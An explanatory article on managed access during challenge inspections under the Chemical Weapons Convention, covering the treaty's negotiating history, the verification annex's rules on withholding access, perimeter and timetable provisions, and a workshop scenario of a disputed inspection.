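# Managed access during challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

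## Challenge inspections and the problem of secrets

Managed access is a set of negotiated limits on what international inspectors may see and do at a site under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons. A government that uses these limits to protect unrelated secrets must resolve the inspectors' suspicion by other means. The rules matter most in a challenge inspection, in which a member state that suspects another of breaking the treaty asks for inspectors to visit a named site at short notice.

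Suppose inspectors want to know whether a bunker on an air base holds chemical munitions. It actually holds a nuclear missile, and the shape of one section of that missile is secret. The host government can cover the section and let the inspectors look at everything else in the bunker, but it then owes them further evidence about what is under the cover. It might lift one edge, or let them use an ultrasonic or neutron instrument that shows whether the payload is chemical. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990) recommends that the host work out in advance the "irreducible minimum" of the missile that has to stay hidden. Cooper wrote it while he was technical adviser to the British delegation at the treaty negotiations.

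### The treaty and the people who carry it out

Members of the Convention promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have, along with the factories that made them. The promise binds a state even after an enemy has attacked it with gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 covered only use in war, and according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the new treaty closes a gap by also covering civil wars and domestic conflicts.

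The Convention treats any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Shells and spray tanks designed to release such chemicals also count, even when empty. Because the definition depends on purpose, the same substance can be lawful in one building and a weapon in the next, and no list of suspicious chemicals or factories will be complete.

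The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. All member states sit in its Conference, and 41 of them at a time serve on its Executive Council, which handles business between the Conference's sessions. A Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors.

Most of the inspectors' work is routine. Members declare the plants that handle certain chemicals, and the Secretariat visits a number of them each year under agreed procedures. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which is responsible for the treaty in Britain, describes the aim as checking a member's declarations at first hand. These visits don't require an accusation. But a state that wanted to make nerve gas would be unlikely to do it in a plant it had declared for inspection. The United Kingdom's *Verification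 and Compliance* (1984) argued on these grounds that the treaty needed a "challenge element" beside the routine visits, and Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, calls the result a "safety net". For a challenge inspection to take place, a government that suspects a violation must request it in its own name. The inspection can go to a declared plant or an undeclared site.

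The state that requests a challenge inspection does not carry it out. The Director-General picks the team from a list of specially designated inspectors and must leave out nationals of both the requesting state and the inspected state. But the requesting state may send an observer. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the observer travels to the site and stays in touch with the requesting state's embassy. The team tells the observer what it is finding, and the observer may make recommendations, which the team follows only as far as it sees fit. The inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees. It may also refuse the observer entirely, but the final report will then record the refusal.

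### How a state asks for an inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives each member the right to request a challenge inspection. The request can cover any facility or location on another member's territory or under its jurisdiction or control, but its sole purpose must be to resolve a question of possible non-compliance. Members should first try to settle their doubts by asking each other, and a state that receives such a question has ten days to answer. This step is recommended but not required, so a state can request an inspection without it. The state sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time.

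The request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the observer and the concern, including the treaty provisions that the state may have broken. It must also give "all appropriate information" behind the concern. Article IX sets no standard of evidence beyond that phrase, so the requesting state does not have to meet a threshold such as probable cause. This vagueness suited negotiating countries with good satellites and spies, which worried that a stricter rule would force them to expose their sources (Bernauer, 1990, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Director-General checks that the required items are there and helps the requesting state correct the request if they are not, but has no mandate to judge whether the suspicion is well founded.

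A scenario that Tucker's workshop of arms control experts discussed in 2002 illustrates what evidence might be accepted for a challenge inspection request. In it, the United States asks to inspect a chemical complex in an invented country, citing a pediatrician's report of what a plant worker told her, an intercepted telephone call about missing ingredients, and infrared images of unusual activity at night. This evidence is a proper basis for a request, even though it proves nothing and would also fit a pesticide factory that was behind on an order.

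The inspected state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. Only the Executive Council can stop one, and it must act within 12 hours of receiving the request. To do so, three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. The requesting and inspected states may not take part in the decision, but any seats they hold still count toward the total. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote to stop the inspection, so it goes ahead if at least nine vote the other way, abstain or miss the meeting. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates. In the workshop's scenario, the request reaches The Hague at 7:45 a.m., and the Council meets at 1 p.m. but does not have enough votes to block the inspection.

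Few requests seem likely to fail this test. A government that asked in bad faith would more likely be penalized after the inspection, since the Council reviews every case and can consider making an abusive requester bear some of the cost. Bernauer notes that the victim of an abusive request can also respond with a request of its own, which many observers at the time thought was the strongest deterrent.

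### What an inspection could expose

A right to inspect any site extends to sites that governments would rather not admit exist. Cooper lists chemical plants, ammunition depots, a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex among the possible targets, and calls the list endless. He adds that a state could not plausibly deny the existence of a classified site once another member had asked to inspect it. Delegations of every political group raised the possibility that a state would use a challenge to gather intelligence. Commercial secrets were also at risk, since a company's laboratory could be as attractive a target as an army's. The observer added to these concerns because he or she would work for the accusing government.

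Exempting secret sites from inspection would have given a cheating state a safe place to hide chemical weapons. But full access everywhere would have forced states with nuclear weapons or valuable industrial processes to choose between joining the treaty and keeping their secrets, and some of the states whose membership mattered most had the most secrets to protect. Any workable rule had to let inspectors into a nuclear weapons store without letting them learn anything about the weapons. Negotiators argued for years in the abstract about whether this was possible before anyone reported trying it.

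### From "anytime, anywhere" to the text of 1992

The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum of about forty states in Geneva. In April 1984 George Bush, then the American vice-president, went there to present a draft treaty that allowed challenge inspections anywhere, at any time, with no right of refusal. In *Still Rudderless*, Smithson describes the other delegations as shocked. Until then, governments had used satellites and spies to check compliance with arms control agreements, and the United States and the Soviet Union had not allowed each other even routine visits. The Soviet Union and its allies rejected the plan, insisting that the state under suspicion must have the final say on whether to admit inspectors.

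The American draft was less absolute than its slogan. It included a panel of five countries that would decide whether an inspection could go ahead: the two superpowers, one more state from each of their camps, and one neutral or non-aligned state. Most delegations disliked this. They thought every member should have the right to start an inspection, and they saw that the neutral member would often have the casting vote. The Council's 12-hour vote serves a similar purpose, but an inspection no longer needs approval and goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

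Britain proposed a compromise in July 1986. As the minister Renton described it to Parliament in Hansard (1986), a challenged state would have ten days to demonstrate its compliance, normally by admitting an international team. In exceptional circumstances it could refuse direct inspection if it proved its compliance in some other way. The proposal already contained the core idea of managed access, that a state may withhold access if it compensates with other proof. But it went further than the eventual treaty, because it would have let a state keep inspectors out entirely.

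The United States did not support the British proposal and, in Bernauer's account, proposed "managed access" instead. In the working documents of 1989, this meant only that the host could point out sensitive equipment and suggest how the inspectors might work around it. The inspectors did not have to accept these suggestions, but could if they found them adequate for their mission.

The Soviet Union had meanwhile changed its position, and in the second half of 1987 it accepted mandatory challenge inspections at all facilities, which was more than Britain had asked for. This removed the main obstacle but revealed misgivings that other governments had not needed to voice while the Soviet Union refused. These governments included China and several leading members of the Group of 21, the group of neutral and non-aligned states, among them Argentina, Brazil, India and Yugoslavia. They never explained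 their reasons in much detail, and Bernauer can only guess that their industries and armed forces were worried and that hostile neighbors were a concern.

By the end of 1989 the argument had narrowed to the "last word" problem: who decides what happens if the host offers less than full access and the requesting state is not satisfied. Most Western and Socialist delegations said that the inspection should then go ahead in full. China and India leaned towards leaving the decision to the inspection team. Some members of the Group of 21 wanted to take the dispute to the Executive Council, but their opponents feared that the Council would stall or vote along political lines.

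The United States then moved a long way from its 1984 position. In May 1991 Bush, by now president, dropped two other American demands: the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and the right to keep a small stockpile until every chemical-armed state had joined. Challenge inspection was the last big obstacle. On 15 July the United States, with Britain, Japan and Australia as co-sponsors, presented a plan that favored the inspected state. Covington (1991), an American colonel who worked on the negotiations for the Joint Staff, sets out the terms. The two sides could negotiate over access for up to six and a half days. The host could restrict or deny entry to particular buildings if it offered other ways to satisfy the inspectors. This was still called "managed access", but the host, rather than the inspectors, would now have the final say on what they inspected.

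This plan split the alliances of the 1980s. France and Germany, both American allies, wanted more intrusive inspections and became the plan's loudest critics in Geneva, while China and the non-aligned states supported it. In London, a member of Parliament asked whether the government still believed in inspection "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" remained essential, but did not repeat the older phrase (Hansard, 1991).

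Covington maintains that the slogan had always gone well beyond what the United States intended in 1984. That is hard to reconcile with Smithson's and Bernauer's descriptions of the American draft, and he was defending the new plan when he wrote it. *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, a hostile account from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says the Bush administration admitted that its earlier proposal was unrealistic. The timing suggests a simpler explanation, that demanding unlimited access carried little risk for Washington as long as Moscow was sure to reject it, but after 1987 American officials had to consider the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own weapons plants.

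The Conference on Disarmament adopted the final draft in September 1992, and the treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997. Its text lies between the positions of 1984 and 1991. As in the first American draft, no site is exempt and no state may refuse a challenge inspection. No member has yet requested one. The host must admit the inspectors to the site within four and a half days of their arrival in the country, sooner than the 1991 plan would have required. Once they are inside, however, the inspectors and the host negotiate how much the inspectors see of any particular place, and the host may take measures to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

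The Convention gives neither the host nor the inspection team the final say over access to a particular room, and it provides no arbiter if they disagree. In practice the host decides, because the inspectors have no power to force entry. However, their report must assess how much access they received and whether it was enough for them to do their job, and it goes to every member of the treaty.

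## What a state may withhold and what it owes in return

Part X of the Convention's verification annex sets out the rules on managed access. Paragraph 38 requires the inspected state to provide access within the requested perimeter, the boundary that the requesting state draws around the site it suspects. The inspected state can negotiate what inspectors see of each building or room inside. It may therefore be able to keep them out of one laboratory without breaking the treaty, but it must let them inside the perimeter.

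The requesting state cannot get around this by drawing a tight perimeter, because the perimeter must run at least ten meters outside any building. The U.S. government explains in its article-by-article analysis that, without this rule, a state could draw the perimeter along a building's outer walls, and the duty to give access within the perimeter would become a duty to let inspectors into the building.

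Article IX contains the same bargain in general form, giving the inspected state both the obligation and the right to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. Negotiators added the word "right" to reassure some developing countries that feared abusive inspection requests. A state facing a false accusation could then insist on the chance to disprove it.

### Grounds for withholding access

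Under paragraph 41, the host must allow "the greatest degree of access", but may take account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches and seizures. It may also take the measures necessary to protect national security. Paragraph 48 lets the host protect any confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, including company secrets.

The constitutional exception mattered most to the United States, whose Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches. The U.S. government holds that limiting inspectors' access to comply with its constitutional procedures would not violate the Convention. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to conduct inspections*, no inspection may take place in the country unless the U.S. National Authority, the government body responsible for the treaty, authorizes it. If the owner of a site objects, Tucker notes, the National Authority must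 obtain a criminal warrant that specifies the place and the purpose. If a site has several owners, it needs a separate warrant for each one who objects.

The Fourth Amendment allows a warrant only on probable cause. An American judge could therefore require stronger evidence than the Convention requires of the requesting state. This could stall an inspection of a private factory even after the Executive Council had allowed it.

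According to Tucker, most other countries do not require a magistrate's warrant. Australia does if the occupier refuses consent, but the test is easier to meet. Under Australia's implementing act (Australian Government, 2014), a magistrate may issue the warrant on sworn evidence that entry is reasonably necessary for the challenge inspection. To search for evidence of a crime under the same act, an inspector needs reasonable grounds for suspicion.

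The U.S. government takes the constitutional exception to refer to a state's fundamental domestic laws, so a parliament probably could not create grounds for withholding access by passing an ordinary secrecy act. The exception also concerns private property and persons, at least in the American case, so it would be of little use to an army that wanted to close a depot to inspectors.

National security is a much broader ground. The Convention defines neither national security nor the "sensitive installations" that a host may protect, and the U.S. government observes that a host can interpret that term broadly. The host must have a legitimate reason for invoking paragraph 41 but does not have to tell the inspectors what it is.

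A host may not use either ground to conceal a violation. This prohibition has little effect during the inspection, because the inspectors do not yet know whether there is a violation to conceal. A host hiding nerve gas will give the same explanation as a host protecting a code-breaking machine. The inspectors cannot test that explanation, so they have to test whatever the host offers in place of access.

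### What the host owes instead

Paragraph 42 requires a host that gives less than full access to places, activities or information to make "every reasonable effort" to clear up the suspicion by other means. Under paragraph 49, the host must also make every reasonable effort to show that each object, building, container or vehicle the team has not fully seen has no connection with the suspicion in the request. The annex gives two examples of how to do this, lifting part of a cover and letting the inspectors look into a room from its entrance, but the host may use other methods.

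Paragraph 49 expressly includes anything that the host has protected under paragraph 48. A host that covers a machine therefore has an obligation to the inspectors under paragraph 49, even if the cover is lawful.

The host only has to make every reasonable effort, however. The U.S. government stresses that paragraph 49 is not an absolute requirement to demonstrate compliance. A host that has offered all the evidence it reasonably can has met its obligation, even if the inspectors leave unconvinced. It also has to address only the suspicion in the request. If the requesting state alleged that a plant was making nerve gas, the host has to show that a locked room is not used to make or store it, but does not have to reveal what the room is for.

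This might tempt a requesting state to word its suspicion as broadly as possible, so that the host would have more to disprove. But participants in Tucker's workshop thought a vague mandate was one of the two main ways an inspection could fail. Doubts would remain however much the host cooperated, because nobody could say what would settle them.

### What the inspectors owe

The inspectors have obligations too. Under paragraph 44, they may use only the methods they need to establish the facts about the suspected violation. They may not seek or record clearly unrelated information unless the host asks them to, which it might do if an unrelated project explained something that looked suspicious. They also may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

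Under paragraph 45, the team should start with the least intrusive procedures it considers acceptable and move to more intrusive ones only as it considers necessary. The team makes both judgments, so a host cannot insist on a glance through a doorway just because that is the least intrusive option. Under paragraph 46, the team must consider the host's proposals for protecting sensitive things at any stage of the inspection, but need not accept them.

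A separate annex on confidentiality governs information after the inspectors have seen it. They may not disclose it even after they leave the OPCW, and they sign secrecy agreements that run for five years beyond their employment. The Director-General can discipline an inspector who leaks and, in a serious case, can waive the inspector's legal immunity, which would allow the injured state to sue or prosecute. But the OPCW itself is not liable for a leak. These remedies cannot make leaked information secret again, so a host has reason to cover a sensitive design even if it trusts the inspectors.

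### Whether the inspectors must agree

If the inspectors reject the host's proposal to keep a machine covered, the Convention does not clearly settle whether the host may keep it covered anyway.

Paragraph 48 gives the host "the right to take measures" to protect sensitive installations and confidential information. It lists seven examples, from removing papers to limiting which inspectors may enter, and does not mention the inspectors' consent. The U.S. government interprets the paragraph as allowing the host to take the measures it determines are necessary, including measures not on the list, and to deny access to buildings within the perimeter.

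The American analysis also concludes that inspectors need the host's agreement for everything they do inside the perimeter. In other inspections, they have a general right to interview staff, examine records, and obtain photographs and samples. In a challenge inspection, paragraph 47 requires them to negotiate each of these.

Tucker's workshop took the opposite view of protective measures, holding that the host can use a managed access technique "only if the inspection team agrees to it". The workshop summary gives no legal argument for this, but the treaty offers some support. Paragraph 47 requires the two sides to negotiate the extent of access, which would mean little if the host could impose its own terms. Paragraph 46 refers to the host's "proposals", a word that implies the team can turn them down. One of the listed measures is random selective access, in which inspectors may enter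 only a set number of buildings but choose which ones. Even here, the inspectors "are requested" to make the selection.

The American reading fits the text better. Where the drafters wanted both sides to consent, they wrote that in. Additional monitoring of the site's exits, for example, needs the agreement of the team and the host, but paragraph 48 has no such condition. However, the American analysis interprets "negotiate" one-sidedly, giving the host a veto over the inspectors' activities but the inspectors no veto over the host's restrictions. It also comes from a government that had argued in 1991 for the host to make the final decision. The workshop was an off-the-record discussion among 28 experts, several of them American officials, and its summary has no legal authority.

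For some protective measures, the meaning of paragraph 48 makes no practical difference. A host can clear desks and log off computers before the inspectors arrive, without asking anyone. It needs the inspectors' cooperation for random selective access, because they have to do the selecting, and for limiting what their instruments report about a sample, because they have to set up the instruments accordingly. The inspectors can refuse to cooperate with measures like these.

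If talks over the covered machine fail, the two readings lead to different results. On the American reading, the host may keep the cover on but owes the inspectors other evidence about what is under it. It breaks the treaty only if it makes a poor effort to provide that evidence. On the workshop's reading, a cover the inspectors have not accepted denies them access, so the host is in breach as soon as it insists on keeping the cover on.

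The cover stays on in both cases, and delay favors the host because the inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. In one case the team could report that the host used its rights but offered weak evidence, and in the other that the host violated its obligations. The workshop's participants expected a deadlock over access to make the inspection inconclusive, which suggests that they did not think the team would achieve much by refusing to agree.

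### A refused room

The workshop's scenario includes such a dispute. The inspectors at the chemical complex in the invented country want to see a three-story research laboratory. The host says that the laboratory does confidential government work and lets them into five of its 15 rooms, which the inspectors pick at random by number. On the way out, the team leader notices what seems to be a high-security area down a hallway and asks to see it. The host refuses, arguing that random selective access entitles the inspectors only to the rooms they picked.

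This argument omits the host's duty under paragraph 49. The host may have been entitled to limit the inspectors to five rooms, but it still owed them evidence about the secure area, and in the scenario it offers none. It would be in breach even under the reading most favorable to hosts.

To meet its obligation, the scenario's host needs to provide evidence that would look different if people were making or storing chemical weapons in that area. The five rooms the inspectors have already seen are no substitute, because the extra security suggests that the area has a different use. The host allows samples from the complex's waste-treatment plant instead of some suspicious drums, and the inspectors find no trace of the chemicals on Schedule 1, one of the treaty's three lists of agents and their ingredients. Clean waste water is some evidence against large-scale production, but it does not rule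 out finished weapons in a storeroom, or a laboratory that puts its waste in drums.

The best alternative depends on what the secret is. Suppose the area contains a new electronic sensor for the air force. The host could cover the sensor, open the door and let the inspectors see that the room has no reaction vessels or chemical stores. If the cover could hide a few shells, the host could lift a corner or let an inspector take a wipe sample from the floor beside it, since chemical analysis would reveal little about how the sensor works.

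Now suppose the secret is the recipe for a new pesticide. A view from the doorway would settle much less, because a laboratory that made nerve gas might have similar equipment. The inspectors would need a sample, but a full analysis could reveal the recipe. The host could ask them to test only for chemicals on the treaty's lists, and could support the result with records of the ingredients it had bought. This would be a reasonable answer to an accusation about a known nerve agent, but a poor one if the accusation concerned a new agent, which the restricted test would miss because it would not be on the lists. The host would then have to consider a fuller analysis, perhaps with its own staff watching, and accept some risk to the recipe.

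A host that offered nothing would find it hard to claim that it had made every reasonable effort. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that one lesson from Britain's trials at its own government facilities was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access.

### Declared sites and alleged use

A host can withhold less at a site it has already declared to the OPCW. Paragraph 51 covers declared chemical weapons stores, the factories that made the weapons, the plants that destroy them, and commercial plants that handle chemicals on the treaty's lists. Some of these sites have a facility agreement, a standing arrangement on which areas inspectors may enter and what they may do there. Within those terms, the team has unimpeded access and does not have to negotiate room by room. If a site has no agreement, the general rules for routine inspections apply.

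Managed access applies again when inspectors want to go beyond what a routine inspection would allow. They might reach that point quickly in a large chemical works because, according to the U.S. government, only the declared plant itself has declared status, not the rest of the works. States also declare many ordinary chemical plants under the broader heading "other chemical production facilities", but these count as undeclared in a challenge inspection.

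Paragraph 52 covers sites that a state has declared as former chemical weapons development sites, such as laboratories and test ranges. The host may limit access to areas unrelated to chemical weapons, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to show that they are unrelated. The United States interprets this wording as implying that inspectors would normally have full access to everything else, which gives them their strongest rights at the sites where cheating is least likely.

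Hosts have the least control over access when the accusation is that someone has used chemical weapons. Part XI of the verification annex governs these investigations. Paragraph 15, reproduced in acts.co.za's *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, gives the team a right of access to every area the alleged attack could have affected, as well as to hospitals, refugee camps and any other location the team considers relevant. The team must consult the host about access but does not have to negotiate it.

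Inspectors can also collect whatever types and quantities of samples they consider necessary, interview witnesses and examine victims. The U.S. government says the rules differ because hosts have less need to protect unrelated secrets in these cases. It adds that a state may request such an investigation on its own territory, and would then presumably want the inspectors to see as much as possible.

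It is less clear whether managed access disappears entirely in an investigation of alleged use. A state can request such an investigation either as a challenge inspection or as part of an appeal for help against chemical weapons. The U.S. government holds that if the state requests a challenge inspection, the rules of Part X apply alongside those of Part XI. But under paragraph 19 of Article IX, which Tucker reprints, the inspectors follow Part X "or, in the case of alleged use," Part XI. Read literally, this leaves no room for managed access. On the American view, a host might still try to invoke it if the inspectors asked to see the air base from which the attack was allegedly launched.

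## Preparing the site, fixing the perimeter and meeting the deadlines

A government facing a challenge inspection may learn which site the inspectors want to see only 12 hours before they land. The requesting state can send its request first and the exact location later, as long as the Director-General can still give the host 12 hours' notice. The host will probably hear about the request itself sooner, either because it sits on the Executive Council or because a Council member tells it, so Tucker's workshop advised requesting states not to reveal the site too early.

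Twelve hours is too little time to work out which features of a building are secret, what inspectors could safely see instead and who should escort them, so a host has to do most of this work before anyone requests an inspection.

### Planning for each sensitive area

Cooper recommends that national officials and local staff plan together for every site with areas they could not open fully, beginning with the smallest feature that has to stay hidden. For each area, they would then settle on an opening offer, fallback positions that reveal progressively more, and a final limit.

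Suppose a hangar houses an experimental aircraft whose engine intake has a secret shape, and another state alleges that the air base is fitting its planes with spray tanks for nerve agent. The host might first let inspectors look in from the hangar door, with the whole aircraft under a cover. If that did not satisfy them, it could let them walk around the aircraft and search the rest of the hangar, and then uncover the wings and belly, where spray tanks would hang. At most, it might let an inspector take a wipe sample beside the intake, which would stay covered. A host that had classified the whole hangar as secret could only refuse access or allow it in full.

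Cooper thinks a restrictive opening offer may be enough, but it can backfire. In the early British trials, inspectors had to fight for access and sometimes found that a building they had struggled to enter was empty. They became more suspicious and demanded more. Cooper therefore warns against hiding as much as possible everywhere, and a host does better to save its restrictive offers for areas that contain real secrets. He adds that inspectors who find the host helpful are likely to leave sooner and to be more tactful about its sensitive areas.

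### Advice for hosts and training for escorts

The United States has a Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program for sites that foreign inspectors might visit. An internal Department of Defense instruction, *DoDI 5205.10* (2009), describes it as a security education program whose specially trained staff advise these sites. An earlier department directive required the program to produce educational materials and to support industrial facilities as well as other defense sites.

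One of these materials is the On-Site Inspection Agency's *Guide for Initial and Systematic Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a checklist for site managers. It covers routine inspections of declared sites, but most of its questions would also apply to a challenge inspection. Managers have to consider what alternatives they can offer if they limit access, what they do not want photographed, where a sample might reveal something sensitive, and whom the inspectors should not interview. Under interviews, the checklist includes the prompt "Disgruntled employee?" A host could have an innocent reason for keeping such an employee from inspectors, since an angry employee might invent a violation, but doing so could also exclude someone who had seen a real one.

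The checklist has separate reminders to brief the escorts on access, sampling and photography. In the United States, escorts stay with the inspectors and the observer throughout a challenge inspection, according to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), an overview by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that would host inspections of private companies. Escorts therefore have many chances to reveal a secret in conversation. Cooper describes careful control of dialogue as perhaps the most ordinary way to protect secrets, and so the easiest to overlook.

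John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that hosts who do not know an answer should find it rather than give a wrong or incomplete one. He also advised hosts to be open wherever they had no specific security concern, because openness made them more credible. But in the British trials, inspectors became suspicious when a host seemed too helpful, because they felt the host was leading them.

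A challenge inspection would also require many more escorts than a routine one. A routine industrial inspection in Britain usually involves two to four inspectors and three official escorts, according to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from UKNA, the British office that provides the escorts. In the workshop's scenario, the OPCW sends 30 inspectors to a complex of about 50 structures. Participants expected such a team to work around the clock in eight-hour shifts, so the host would need trained escorts for every shift.

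American companies can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for an assistance visit before an inspection. After the OPCW announces an inspection, the Bureau asks the company for its consent and, if available, offers free help with preparations. The State Department decides when to tell the company, which may therefore have less than 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land.

### The timetable

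Most of the deadlines run from the time the inspectors reach the point of entry, usually an airport. The host must bring them to the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree about the perimeter, they can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours, which brings the total to the best-known limit, 108 hours. The inspection itself can then last up to 84 hours, so it ends within eight days of the inspectors' arrival in the country.

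The table sets the limits for an undeclared site beside the events of the workshop's scenario.

| Hours after arrival | What the Convention requires by then | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | The Director-General tells the host which site the team will inspect | 4:00 a.m., July 2: the host receives notice of a team due at 4:20 p.m. |
| 0 | The team arrives at the point of entry | 5:00 p.m., July 2: four inspectors land, 40 minutes late |
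| 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site | This deadline falls at 5:00 a.m., July 3 |
| 24 | The host accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 9:00 a.m., July 3 (hour 16): the host proposes a larger perimeter |
| 36 | The host brings the team to the perimeter | 2:00 a.m., July 4 (hour 33): the team arrives |
| 108 | Any remaining perimeter talks end, and the host gives access | 5:00 a.m., July 7: the team enters |
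| 192 | The inspection ends, unless the host agrees to extend it | 5:00 p.m., July 10: the team finishes |

The host in the scenario uses nearly all the time it can. By hour 17, the Technical Secretariat has told the inspectors to accept the proposed perimeter with one small change. But the host keeps them at the airport until the other 26 inspectors have landed and it has examined their equipment. It agrees to the change only at hour 28, although talks at the point of entry should end by hour 24. A five-hour drive follows, and the opening briefing ends at hour 36. The inspectors then have to wait outside the agreed perimeter for another 72 hours.

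Checking the equipment can take four to six hours if the host insists on confirming every manufacturer and model number. A host that wanted to appear cooperative could send some inspectors ahead to the site while its officials checked the equipment. It could also start driving the team to the site at hour 12.

The 84 hours run continuously, so every delay inside the site reduces the time for inspection. In the scenario, the host sends all the workers home and leaves only the manager of the complex. The host says this will give the inspectors greater access, but they have to wait outside several buildings while people look for the keys.

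### Shorter limits at declared sites

A host has less time if it has declared the site to the OPCW. It must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours, and the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan can take at most three more. The inspectors can therefore enter a declared chemical weapons store or a plant that handles scheduled chemicals by hour 27, and must finish by hour 111. At an undeclared site, they might have to wait until hour 108 to enter. This slower timetable applies to ordinary chemical plants that count as undeclared in a challenge inspection.

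At former chemical weapons development sites, the host has up to 12 hours after the team reaches the final perimeter to negotiate and begin managed access. If the team arrives there at hour 24, access must begin by hour 36, and the inspection ends by hour 120.

At a declared site, the perimeter is also less likely to cause a dispute. If the requested perimeter lies within the declared one, the declared perimeter applies unless the host agrees to a smaller one. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a 24-hour limit for reaching a declared site, with no exception for a change of perimeter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text gives the same limit, but its timetable allows 36 hours if the host proposes a different perimeter and the inspectors accept it, which would move the start of the inspection to hour 39.

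### Drawing the perimeter

The requested perimeter must stay at least ten meters from buildings and run at least ten meters outside any security fence it encloses. It may not cut through an existing security fence. If the requesting state breaks these rules, the inspectors redraw the line. According to Tucker's workshop, one continuous line must surround the whole site, even if the site consists of several separate areas.

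A host that objects to the requested perimeter can propose an alternative perimeter, which must contain the whole of the requested one. The host should keep the two lines close together by meeting at least two of three conditions: the new area is not significantly larger, the distance between the lines is short and uniform, or part of the requested perimeter is visible from the alternative one. The final perimeter is the line that applies once the two sides agree or time runs out.

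An honest host might enlarge the perimeter to keep inspectors farther from a secret laboratory. Inspectors may work in a band up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter, where they can point monitoring instruments towards the site and take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water. If the requested perimeter passes ten meters from the laboratory, they could spend three days close to its walls before they enter the site.

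The layout of the land can also be a reason to move the perimeter. In the scenario, the host moves it to the outer edge of a railroad and the far side of a highway, so that part of the band falls on public land. The inspectors may enter buildings in the band only if the host agrees.

A dishonest host might enlarge the perimeter to gain more places to hide things. Once the inspectors arrive, they watch the exits from the alternative perimeter, even if they have not accepted it. A truck could carry drums from a suspect building to a shed in the added area without passing through a watched exit. The workshop warned that inspectors face a "needle in the haystack" problem if the area is large and they do not know which buildings to suspect.

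A larger perimeter also has a drawback for the host, which must provide access to the added area. But the 108-hour deadline covers only the area inside the requested perimeter, so the host could open that area first.

If the two sides cannot agree on a perimeter at the airport, the host takes the inspectors to its alternative perimeter and the talks continue there. If they still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors arrive, the alternative perimeter becomes final. The host can therefore secure its preferred perimeter by waiting. The inspectors can use the time to press for a better perimeter, but this may delay the start of the inspection. They also have the right to use satellite navigation equipment and local landmarks to check that the host has brought them to the correct site.

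### Watching the exits

By hour 12, the host must start recording every land, air and water vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or make video recordings. It can also let some inspectors travel to the site early and do the recording themselves.

Otherwise, it may be a long time before anyone independent watches the exits. A host that learns the location 12 hours before the inspectors land can wait until 12 hours after they land to start its records, leaving 24 hours with no record. For another 24 hours, until the inspectors reach the site, the only records may be the host's own. Tucker's workshop reports that the OPCW considers this procedure "utterly lacking in credibility". A violator could load a truck and drive it away on the first day, although the requesting state might see it if its satellites were watching the site.

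The inspectors take over the monitoring of exits when they reach the perimeter. They identify the vehicle exits, log and film the traffic, and can go to any other part of the perimeter under escort to check that nothing is leaving there. They can also inspect departing vehicles, but only under managed access. If a truck is carrying a secret radar, for example, the host can keep the radar covered and show the inspectors the rest of the cargo. The host must then give them other evidence about the radar, as it must for anything it covers inside the site.

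The inspectors may not search people, vehicles entering the site, or personal cars leaving it. Their monitoring must not unreasonably delay the site's normal work. In a trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, too many for the inspectors to check, so they concentrated on tanker trucks and large trucks carrying drums. This made sense if the plant was hiding bulk chemicals, but an employee could have taken incriminating documents home in a car.

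### The opening briefing and the inspection plan

Before the inspectors enter the site, its staff brief them on safety, logistics and the layout. The host must give the inspectors a scale map showing all the structures and tell them which staff and records are available. It may also point out the equipment, documents and areas it considers sensitive. The briefing can last up to three hours, although the British guide says one hour is usually enough for a routine inspection.

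The host can use the briefing to explain things that might otherwise look suspicious. Inspectors who come across one-ton containers of chlorine, once used as a war gas, will be less alarmed if they already know which process needs it. Managers following the American checklist rehearse the briefing and consider whether its tone is right. Staff may also drive the inspectors around the site, usually following the manufacturing process from raw materials to finished products.

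The quality of these briefings has varied greatly. According to Tucker's workshop, some of the best came from chemical companies during routine inspections, and some of the worst came from U.S. military sites during challenge inspection exercises, where hosts tended to reveal as little as possible. Such reticence probably does little to protect secrets, because inspectors who do not know what a building is for have more reason to ask to see inside it. The workshop recommended that hosts write and vet a detailed presentation in advance, so that it would be useful without disclosing too much.

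After the briefing, the inspectors give the host an initial plan. It covers which areas they want to enter, what they intend to do there and whether they will split into smaller groups. The host can propose changes for security or practical reasons, or suggest its own plan with convenient routes and times, but the inspectors do not have to accept either.

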